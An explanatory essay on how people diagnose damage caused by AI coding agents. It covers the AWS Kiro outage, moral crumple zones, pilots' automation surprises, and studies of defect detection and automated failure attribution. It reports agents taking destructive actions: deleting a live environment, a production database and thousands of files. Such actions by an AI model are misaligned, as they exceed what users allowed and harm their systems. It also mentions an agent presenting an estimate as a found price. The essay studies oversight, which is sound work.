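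| How the admission came about (invented figures) | Agent admits it when it did the damage | Agent admits it when it did not | Chance that it did the damage, given the admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent raises it unprompted | 60% | 1% | 98% |
| The supervisor accuses the agent | 80% | 40% | 67% |

A guilty agent is more likely to confess if it has been accused, but a confession made after an accusation is much weaker evidence than an unprompted one. An unprompted message that lists the deleted files, like the one Baude found, is good evidence of what happened, especially if the trace contains the matching command. An apology that follows an accusation may only repeat the accusation. The developer whose own tool kept resetting a Git project was convinced that Claude Code was responsible, and an apology from Claude would have seemed to prove it.

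## The objection that no single cause is to blame

Some accident researchers reject the assumption behind all of these explanations, that the damage had a true cause which the supervisor failed to find. They think a serious accident needs several conditions at once, so "the agent did it" and "the user did it" can both mislead.

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied how hospitals and other complex systems break down, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that no single cause is to blame for an accident. Such systems have backups, alarms and trained staff, so a single fault rarely gets through. An accident requires several faults, each necessary but not sufficient. Cook therefore calls it "fundamentally wrong" to name one root cause. He says people do so because of a "social, cultural need to blame", not because they understand the failure technically.

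Cook also warns against hindsight bias. Parts of a complex system are always failing and people are always replacing them. An investigator who finds a badly set permission after an accident may think it should have been obvious, but the system probably contained many similar flaws that never hurt anyone.

*Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, which applies Cook's argument to software, quotes a related point by Hollnagel, Woods, Dekker and Cook that the conditions behind an accident are "usually associated with the pursuit of success". For example, broad permissions let an engineer repair a broken service at night without waiting for access, and an agent lets the engineer do something else meanwhile. Neither looks like a mistake until the two together contribute to an accident.

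### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, caused the failure. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the programs, settings and resources that a service runs on.

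Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the company never published its internal report. The account of what the agent chose to do therefore depends on unnamed employees.

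Amazon's explanation is still stronger than the phrase "user error" suggests. Kiro asks for authorization by default, and its users decide what it may do. People and programs sometimes make mistakes, so companies limit what each account can reach. A careless engineer or a faulty script with that role could have deleted the same environment. Correcting only the agent's judgement would have left this danger in place. Amazon instead required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This guards against mistakes by people as well as agents.

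The employees could answer that Amazon was describing only what might have happened. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* agrees that a person could have made the same error but notes that no person did. An engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live environment to fix a fault in it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's leaders had also set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week.

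How often each tool would cause such an outage matters more than whether any tool could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff use the overly broad role for 2,000 repairs a year. If an engineer wrongly deletes a live environment in one repair out of 20,000, Amazon should expect one such outage every ten years. If an agent does so in one out of 500, Amazon should expect four a year. Narrowing the role would prevent nearly all of these outages whether an engineer or an agent made the repairs, so Amazon could be right about the best fix. But Amazon would still be wrong to have called the AI's involvement a "coincidence", because using the agent would have made an outage 40 times as likely. Amazon has not published the real rates.

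### What would have happened without each condition

If the employees' account is accurate, the outage depended on at least four conditions:

| Condition | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|
| Engineers gave Kiro the task | An engineer would have made the repair by hand, with the same role but probably a less drastic method |
| The role was too broad | AWS would have refused the deletion, and Kiro would have had to stop or try something else |
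| Nobody gave a second approval | A reviewer might have stopped the deletion, if they understood what it would do |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | A smaller repair would have caused a short interruption or none |

All four pass the counterfactual test, although the missing approval passes less clearly, because reviewers sometimes approve bad changes.

Two of the conditions also had the same cause. Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but staff treated the agent as an extension of the engineer. It therefore had the engineer's permissions and could make the change without approval. Someone who lists "broad permissions" and "no approval" as separate faults could fix each one without noticing the practice that caused both.

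The table also doesn't show whether the engineer approved the deletion. Kiro asks its user for authorization by default, so either somebody had changed that setting or the engineer had agreed. Amazon hasn't said which. If the engineer read the proposal and accepted it, that was a fifth contribution, and quite different from leaving the agent unattended.

Blaming only the agent or only the user would lead to a poor fix. A team that blames the agent may wait for a better model and leave the role as it is, while one that blames the user may tell engineers to be careful but keep giving agents the engineers' permissions.

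### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

"User error" also doesn't specify who the user was. Somebody set up the role, an engineer used it, and others decided that an agent could skip the second approval. Readers of Amazon's statement will mostly think of the engineer.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, applies the idea to AI agents and describes people who are "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

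Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the agent would have passed if the team had checked only the output. The team found the fault by reviewing the agent's steps.

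A scientist who had signed off on the result would have been formally responsible for a mistake they could not have detected from the number alone. Reviewing the steps can also take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

Passi and Singh argue that a person can supervise an agent effectively only if they know what it can and can't do, can see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it, and can step in while this still helps. Companies that build agents often provide a pause button or an approval prompt but neglect the knowledge and the view of events that users need to decide when to use it. Passi and Singh want organisations that use agents to arrange access to incident logs in advance, and to decide who may halt an agent or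 withdraw its permissions.

Their evidence comes largely from tests in one laboratory. It shows why supervision is difficult, but it can't show how often people unfairly blame the nearest person.

The four requirements are still useful for judging a particular case. The AWS engineer seems to have had some control, since users can configure Kiro, and could perhaps have watched it work. But "broader permissions than expected" suggests that somebody didn't know what the agent was able to do. It is not known whether the engineer had time to intervene. So the engineer may have deserved some of the blame but also taken some that belonged to whoever set up the role.

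Alexey Grigorev had more control. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code deleted Grigorev's live website and its database. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates. Grigorev said he had relied too much on the agent by letting it make and carry out the changes without the usual safety checks. The case is neither a moral crumple zone, since he could have kept those checks, nor a misdiagnosis, since he knew what the agent had deleted.

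### When people blame an "AI employee"

Blame can also move from people to the machine. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues studied this with the Boston Consulting Group in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026). They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on charts of its staff or workflow.

The researchers then ran an experiment and analysed answers from 813 of these managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups. Afterwards, each manager divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI, with an option for anyone else.

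Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart:

| Outcome in this subgroup | Result with "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | Down 0.07, or 16% |
| Managers who requested another review | 50% | Up 22 points, or 44% |
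| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Accountability managers assigned to the AI | 19% | Up 8 points |

The accuracy score combined how many errors managers found with how many of the things they flagged were really errors. Requests for another review carried a penalty if the manager had already caught most of the errors.

The subgroup was small, with only about 60 managers for each label if it made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey. The evidence that the label shifted accountability more in these organisations than in others was also fairly weak, because the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

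The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. The researchers told the AI-tool group that they had "recently started using" it, but described ALEX-3 as having been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked less because they imagined a longer record of good work. There was no similar drop in accuracy with Alex, who had also been there for six months but was described as a recent hire.

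Publicity for the study made the finding look broader than it was. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop in errors found but doesn't mention that the figure comes from a subgroup, or that most managers showed no clear effect. Krass explains this in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*.

The study measured responsibility, not diagnosis, since the researchers told every manager who had supposedly written the drafts. But naming an agent may encourage people to stop investigating too soon. Krass quotes a manager whose organisation calls its agent Kevin and responds to errors with "Kevin made a mistake". That may well be true, but it doesn't explain what information Kevin had or why nobody checked the work.

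### Why an organisation may prefer one cause

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. These were separate from the Kiro outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the problems listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions.

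Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still said "the cause was unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. This reply addresses the outages but doesn't explain the deletion.

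If only one incident involved AI, whoever made the deletion may have been correcting an exaggeration. They may also have been removing an embarrassing cause. Either way, staff who read only the final version would have had less reason to consider AI as a factor.

The description "unrelated to AI" is hard to defend even on Amazon's own account, because the engineer presumably would not have made that error without the AI tool's bad advice. The outdated wiki, the engineer's trust in the advice and the systems that let the error spread were also causes, but the tool still contributed.

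Amazon has an obvious interest in who or what is blamed because it sells AI agents to AWS customers, as GeekWire points out. In the Kiro case, it both made the agent and employed the person using it. By blaming the user, it accepted some fault as an employer but protected its product. Its critics may have had motives too. Gizmodo reports that Amazon steered its engineers toward Kiro when many preferred rival tools, so some employees may have been glad to see Kiro blamed.

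These motives are a reason to check where each side stopped looking for causes, though they don't show that either side was wrong. Amazon stopped at the permissions and the employees stopped at the agent's choice, but the outage seems to have required both.

### What a correct diagnosis has to include

Even when an accident has many causes, people still need to find out which action did the damage. The engineers restoring Cost Explorer had to know what was missing, what had removed it, and whether the same thing might happen again after they rebuilt it. They could not have learned this just from being told that several factors contributed. The developer who lost 48,000 files could have made a remote copy and restricted the agent's access, but still needed to find the faulty script before anyone reused it.

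A long list of causes can also become an excuse. If the agent's maker can truthfully cite the permissions the user granted and the user can cite the agent's decision, neither has to change anything. The list is useful only if it includes what each cause contributed and who could have changed it.

Cook's objection changes what should count as a misdiagnosis. A supervisor who says "the permissions were too broad" has named a real cause but left out others, so the diagnosis is incomplete but not false. It becomes false if the supervisor adds that the agent played no part, when the agent ran the command that did the deleting. "The agent did it, so our permissions were fine" is also false, because it denies that the permissions were a cause.

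A correct diagnosis has to identify the action that caused the damage, who or what took it, and the main conditions that would let it happen again. It doesn't have to rank these causes or decide who deserves the blame.

This makes short answers hard to score. A developer who explains the loss of the 48,000 files with "no backup" may know about the script but consider the missing backup more important. Another may give the same answer because they think a disk failed. A researcher could tell them apart by asking whether the files would have disappeared if the agent had never run.

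## Whether supervisors miss the evidence or misread it

A supervisor who thinks the files would have disappeared without the agent may have missed the evidence against that belief or misread it. Lapsed attention is likely to make supervisors mostly miss the evidence, while misunderstanding how the agent works is likely to make them misread it.

Of the two studies that bear most directly on this question, one asked airline pilots about surprises they remembered, and the other recorded programmers as they checked an agent's code. The pilots' answers point towards misunderstanding, though less firmly than the researchers concluded. The programmers mostly failed because they lacked evidence, though they had usually tried to get it.

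### What pilots said about their own surprises

For *Models of Automation Surprise*, Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker analysed 200 Dutch airline pilots' answers to a questionnaire about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" In all, 180 pilots described an event. Most events were minor, and only one damaged an aircraft. Some involved no misunderstanding. One pilot explained that an aircraft can turn back towards the start of an approach if the crew programs a new one halfway through, and added, "It is clear why it happens".

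De Boer and Dekker used three of the answers to compare the complacency model with the sensemaking model, in which people keep a mistaken picture until events no longer fit it. In 59% of the 180 events, the pilot reported no loss of trust. Of the 176 pilots who said how they discovered the problem, 89% noticed it themselves, and the others learned of it from an alert or a colleague. In 63% of events, the pilot listed "system malfunction" among the causes. De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three results supported the sensemaking model.

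The result about noticing is weaker than it looks. Pilots can only describe surprises that somebody eventually noticed, and a pilot who notices a problem late may well have been inattentive earlier. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied 234 reports of surprises from a US database of safety reports. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers spotted 20% of the problems before the pilots or at the same moment, and 69% of the cases where an aircraft left its course. No pilot in the Dutch survey credited a controller. (Pilots may be more likely to file a report when a controller has caught the problem, which could explain part of the difference.)

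The pilots' experience may also explain the result about trust. The median pilot in the survey had flown for 7,500 hours, and someone with that much experience has little reason to lose trust over one harmless surprise, whatever caused it.

The published percentages for causes don't all have the same denominator. Pilots could list several causes, and they gave 315 for the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker reported 38 mentions of complacency or too much trust as 12%, which is a share of the 315 causes. As a share of events, it is 21%. But the 63% for malfunction must be a share of events, since 63% of the 315 causes would be 198, more than the number of events.

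| Cause the pilot listed | Mentions | Share of 315 causes | Share of 180 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | about 113 | 36% | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | about 43 | 14% | 24% |
| Too much trust, or complacency | 38 | 12% | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems | about 34 | 11% | 19% |
| Lack of situational awareness | 25 | 8% | 14% |

The approximate counts are based on the assumption that the published figures for wrong input and lack of knowledge are shares of events, like the one for malfunction. If so, pilots mentioned complacency slightly more often than lack of knowledge, which counts against the argument for sensemaking. That argument gets a little support from a separate question, in which pilots rated from 1 to 6 how often each cause contributes to surprises in general. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust 2.9.

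More serious events may also have a different mix of causes. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed accident reports and found that pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents. Investigators may overestimate overconfidence because they know how the flight ended, though pilots may underreport it when describing their own behavior.

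### Whether the malfunctions were real

The case for misunderstanding therefore depends largely on what pilots meant by "system malfunction". They might have meant that something was broken, that the system followed poor programming, or only that it did something they thought it shouldn't. De Boer and Dekker think most pilots meant the last, because aircraft systems seldom fail and must meet strict standards before they can fly. So they counted the 63% as evidence that pilots had misunderstood the automation, although nobody checked what had happened in any of the events.

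The systems' reliability doesn't prove the pilots wrong, because surprises are rare too. De Boer and Hurts, reporting on the same survey in *Automation surprise*, found that a pilot has about three a year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, or 336 a year, which works out to one surprise every 112 flights. If real malfunctions caused 63% of the surprises, each pilot would meet about 1.9 surprising malfunctions a year. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that crews faced an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which would be about 67 flights a year for this pilot. That figure covers all aircraft equipment, and most of the faults presumably had nothing to do with the automation. Still, fewer than 3% of them would have to cause a surprise to reach 1.9 a year.

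Trippe and Mauro's reports provide a better check. Trippe and Mauro could identify what had set off the surprise in 213 cases. The cause was something the pilots had done in 66% of these, and the automation or another technical system in 24%. In about 28 of the cases that began with a pilot's action, the pilot had been dealing with equipment trouble at the time. Counting these, about 37% of the cases involved faulty equipment, still well below 63%. If the Dutch pilots' surprises had the same mix of causes, then in at least a quarter of them the pilots must have blamed a malfunction that hadn't happened.

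This comparison is rough because the cases come from different countries and were collected in different ways. The reports that blamed a malfunction also seldom contained enough detail to confirm it. Still, pilots often complain that the flight computer drops points from a programmed route by itself, and in all 11 such cases that Trippe and Mauro could trace, the pilots' own actions had led to it.

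In the Dutch answers, about 113 of the 180 pilots listed a malfunction and 106 reported no loss of trust, so at least 39 must have done both. Some may have used "malfunction" loosely, but a pilot can also keep trusting a system that has worked for years after one real fault.

Mauro and colleagues asked pilots to explain written accounts of automation that had worked properly, so the pilots' mistakes cannot easily be blamed on a real fault or lapsed attention. Of those who read about the aircraft that missed its altitude limits, 61% gave no acceptable explanation. Fewer than 5% of the pilots in the study had said they knew only a small amount about automation.

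So pilots misread their automation, probably often. But the argument from reliability doesn't apply to AI agents. Users have reported thousands of bugs in coding agents, so someone who blames "the software" for a strange result is more likely to be right than a pilot who does the same.

### Following 71 hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the faults themselves, so they knew what had gone wrong. They gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function of the kind a gym's booking software might need, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over.

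Two of the six functions were correct, two had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a fault that the checks didn't catch. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

In one task, the function was supposed to add up what each member owed and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. If a member pays $50 and gets $50 back, the total should be zero, but the faulty function returns $50. Anyone who tried that example could see the problem. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it, and rerunning the example that came with the task might not either.

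The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants made some check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of these tasks, and examined a relevant risk in 40. They produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 tasks, recognised it in 30, and fixed it in 26 of those 30. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test, for a total of 28.

That leaves 43 failures. The published counts show where they occurred in each of the two rounds of three tasks:

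| Why the defect survived | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant never produced evidence that revealed it | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| The participant had the evidence but misread it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 43 |

Participants missed the evidence in 79% of the failures and misread it in 12%. The first figure is weaker evidence of lapsed attention than it seems, because the 34 cases in the first row are a mixture. Participants relied on the compulsory check alone in only six of them. In five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, so they were paying attention but had the wrong idea about what might be broken.

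The other 23 participants made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. This could fit either explanation. Some may not have wanted to put in more effort, and others may not have known what else to try.

The results by skill level suggest that knowledge mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. But there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and they rated their own ability.

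The experiment probably understates how often people would misread the evidence after an accident. Participants who obtained revealing evidence recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases, but many had designed the test that produced the evidence. Someone who thinks of trying a refund already knows the answer should be zero. A supervisor who opens an agent's log after losing some files hasn't chosen what to look for, and may not know what a normal log looks like. That supervisor is more like Mauro and colleagues' pilots, who had to explain behaviour they hadn't predicted.

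The choice of defects also affected the result. Participants caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, a function meant to merge overlapping classes also merged back-to-back ones, such as a class ending at 10:00 and the next starting then. Only one participant in 12 caught that defect. A different set of six defects might have produced a different balance between missing and misreading the evidence.

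### Confidence after missing a defect

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. (These aren't necessarily the same 34 that had missing evidence.) People who caught the defect were only slightly more confident than those who missed it, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second.

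Participants were better at judging how hard they had looked. Sixteen people caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. They also averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it.

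High confidence could later lead to a misdiagnosis. Suppose the gym notices after a month that its totals are too high. The person who approved the code and remembers being sure of it has reason to suspect the payment records or a recent update instead.

Neither study measured this, because neither asked people whom they blamed for damage that an agent was known to have caused. The pilots named causes, but nobody knew which answers were right. The programmers knew from the start that the agent had written the code, and they never had to explain any damage.

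### Treating passed tests as proof

Some of the programmers' confidence came from seeing the checks pass. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that when the test cases and the compulsory check passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 professional developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Several described the same habit of relying on passed tests instead of reading the code. One said that test results were easier to look through than the agent's code. Another argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product was supposed to do.

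That condition may well not hold, and some of the developers recognised this. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews can't show how common the habit is or whether it persists on longer tasks.

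A developer who stops at a passed test misses evidence by not reading the code. They also misread the test result by assuming the test covers more than it does. The writer who lost 196 web addresses made a similar mistake when every row they checked matched its source. Dissanayake and colleagues' 34 cases of missing evidence must therefore include some misreading too, since every participant had seen a passing result.

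Whether this trust is reasonable depends on how often code that passes is wrong. In the experiment, half of the functions that passed the checks at first had a silent defect, though participants couldn't have known that. Suppose in a developer's ordinary work the figure is one in 50. Accepting a pass is then right 98% of the time, and reading all the code may not be worth the effort for a minor feature. After damage appears, the developer has to stop treating the old pass as proof that the code works, because code that has caused damage is much more likely than average to be defective.

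Dhanorkar and colleagues found other shortcuts that could cause more trouble for someone investigating damage. Some developers judged an agent's work by its plan, and one said they didn't care what it did in between. A plan shows what the agent intended, and the agent that deleted the 48,218 files intended to rebuild the mirror. A supervisor who read only its plan would have found nothing wrong.

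Developers also tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but someone so new to Go was in a poor position to judge them.

### Does one failure teach people to look?

If people check too little because nothing has gone wrong, a visible failure should make them check more. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

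The programming experiment tested this. Participants met the silent defect either before or after the function that visibly failed the checks. Overall, the order made no difference. They caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after.

The timing seemed to matter more. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax again, as the complacency model would predict.

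The groups were very small, with 12 people in the first and six in the second, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The groups also mostly had different tasks, some much harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

The published figures don't quite agree either. Forty percent of 35 defects is 14, but the two groups together caught only 13. If the extra one belonged to the second group, its result would be 2 out of 11, and chance could fairly easily produce a difference that large between the groups (p = 0.14 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

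Feedback may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They made an extra check no more often than before, in about 91% of tasks compared with 92%, but they recognised more of the defects. Four of the five misreadings came before the feedback.

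This improvement may not come from the feedback alone, because every participant received it and had also had more practice. One participant said that learning of a failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which suggests they had become wary of the experiment more than of the agent. Still, the feedback could plausibly work better than the failed check, because it could show participants that they had approved a mistake, while the check showed only that the agent could make one.

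Even people who know they have failed can misjudge why. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, many players responded to a bad score by changing their attack when the problem was more likely their defence. Supervisors who misdiagnose a loss don't even know they have failed. Someone who blames a disk for files that an agent deleted has no reason to think they wrongly approved anything, and will probably check the agent's next job no more carefully than the last.

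## Whether better records and tools lead people to the right cause

A supervisor who blames a disk for files that an agent deleted could learn the real cause from a good record, but they might never open it, or might read it as confirming what they already believed. In the experiments so far, better records have helped people explain failures they already knew about much more than they have helped people notice failures.

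### What a complete trace leaves open

A reader can tell from the commands and results in a trace that the agent ran a deletion script and that the script finished without an error. But a long session may have hundreds of entries, and nothing marks the relevant one.

The cause may also lie outside the agent's steps. *TRACE* (2026), a study of failures that begin in the material an agent reads, includes a test case in which an instruction file lets invoices under $50,000 go straight to accounts payable, although company policy sets the limit at $25,000. When a $45,000 invoice arrives, the agent is expected to follow the file and ignore two entries showing that the purchasing department still has to review it. Anyone reading that trace would see the agent overlook two warnings and might well call it careless, which would leave the outdated file in place to mislead the next agent.

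It isn't rare for a run to fail for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and set aside 12 for this reason. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 academic works along with practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. The cause can even predate the trace, as with the stored notes in Chen and colleagues' survey of agents that update their own memory.

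Even when the cause is in the trace, reading may not be enough to identify it. Suppose an agent rereads the same file five times and then deletes the wrong folder. The rereading looks like confusion, but the agent may do it just as often in runs that go well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They want researchers to carry out the counterfactual test by restoring the run to a point partway through, changing only the suspected part of its history, and letting the same agent continue.

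### Asking a model to find the mistake

In automated failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task along with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, where several agents share a job. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before they conferred. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

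Researchers define the responsible step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the first step after which failure is inevitable. If an agent moves a needed file to the recycle bin at step 10 and empties the bin at step 20, the responsible step is step 10 under Zhang and colleagues' definition but step 20 under this one, because the agent could have restored the file until then. Someone rewriting the agent's instructions needs the earlier step, while someone deciding where to require approval may prefer the later one.

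In *VerifyMAS* (May 2026), Qiao, Tong and colleagues had a model consider one possible error at a time, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements", and decide whether the full log supported it, contradicted it or left it open. The model then named the agent responsible for each supported error. The researchers scored answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed errors and false accusations. On the Aegis-Bench collection, the method raised GPT-4.1's score from 37.5 to 49.5 for naming agents and from 20.7 to 28.0 for naming types of error. But its score for matching the right agent with the right error rose only from 7.4 to 7.6. These scores can't be compared with the 14.2%, because the researchers didn't ask for the decisive step.

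Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on logs from Who&When. On short logs, which averaged nine steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 66.7% of the time and the right step 50.8% of the time. On long logs, which averaged 29 steps, it did better on the agent (82.1%) and worse on the step (35.7%). The best step scores from any model were 52.4% on short logs and 39.3% on long ones. These are much higher than the 2025 scores, but judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long logs, so one answer changes a long-log score by about 3.6 points.

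Scores on a newer collection, Who&When Pro, look much better. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, they know which step caused the failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution there is "nearly saturated". Some of that success may come from shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset the agent never wrote any reasoning after the inserted error, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found a similar problem in other test sets, where a rule that names the last step without reading anything scored between 67% and 96%.

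*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores models' diagnoses without using labels. The researchers gave 13 leading models 62 failed runs from a simulated shop's back office and asked them to choose one step in each run and supply a better action. They then restored the run to that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, and another five times with the agent's own action. A model's score is the success rate with its correction minus the success rate without it.

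Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step to change but came eighth at repairing the run, so agreement about the step can be a poor guide to a fix. A successful repair doesn't always identify the original mistake either, because an agent can recover from an early error if it gets the right information later.

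In the first test, the models knew that every run had failed. In a second test, Canale and Soulis had models watch runs as they happened, without knowing how they would end, and let each model intervene once before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was worse at catching failures than at explaining them, and its score on the same 62 failures fell from 45.2 to 30.6. Three other models showed no clear change.

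### Giving the record to people

People show a similar difference. The most direct test of diagnosis is in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), where 20 people each examined three coding agent failures. They had a raw trace for one, a trace and a chatbot's explanation for another, and a structured report for the third. A purpose-built tool produced the report, which included a diagram, an explanation and suggested fixes.

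| Accuracy in naming the root cause | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff (10 people) | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical staff (10 people) | 18% | 52% | 76% |

The first column is evidence that records alone would not cure misdiagnosis. These people had the full trace, knew the agent had failed and had no other task, yet even the technical staff were wrong more often than right. They seem to have needed help interpreting the trace, which is what we would expect if people misdiagnose failures because they misunderstand how the agent works.

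The third column is harder to interpret because the report included the answer. The reviewers who graded people's proposed fixes said the fixes directly incorporated the report's suggestions. The tool's classifier put failures in the right category 82% of the time, so someone who trusts every report will sometimes accept a wrong cause. The three failures also differed in difficulty, which may account for part of the gap.

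*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays of the same agent sessions. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it went wrong and why, using the ordinary terminal log for five questions and an interactive diagram of the agent's steps for the other five. They got 76% right with the log, at 99.7 seconds a question, and 95% right with the diagram, at 44 seconds a question. This is good evidence that layout matters, but the right answer was always among the options, whereas a supervisor who finds files missing has to think of the cause without a list to choose from.

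*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that asked whether a web-browsing agent had made any mistake. In the first, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only half of the people who got a wrong answer noticed, and none of them worked out the correct one.

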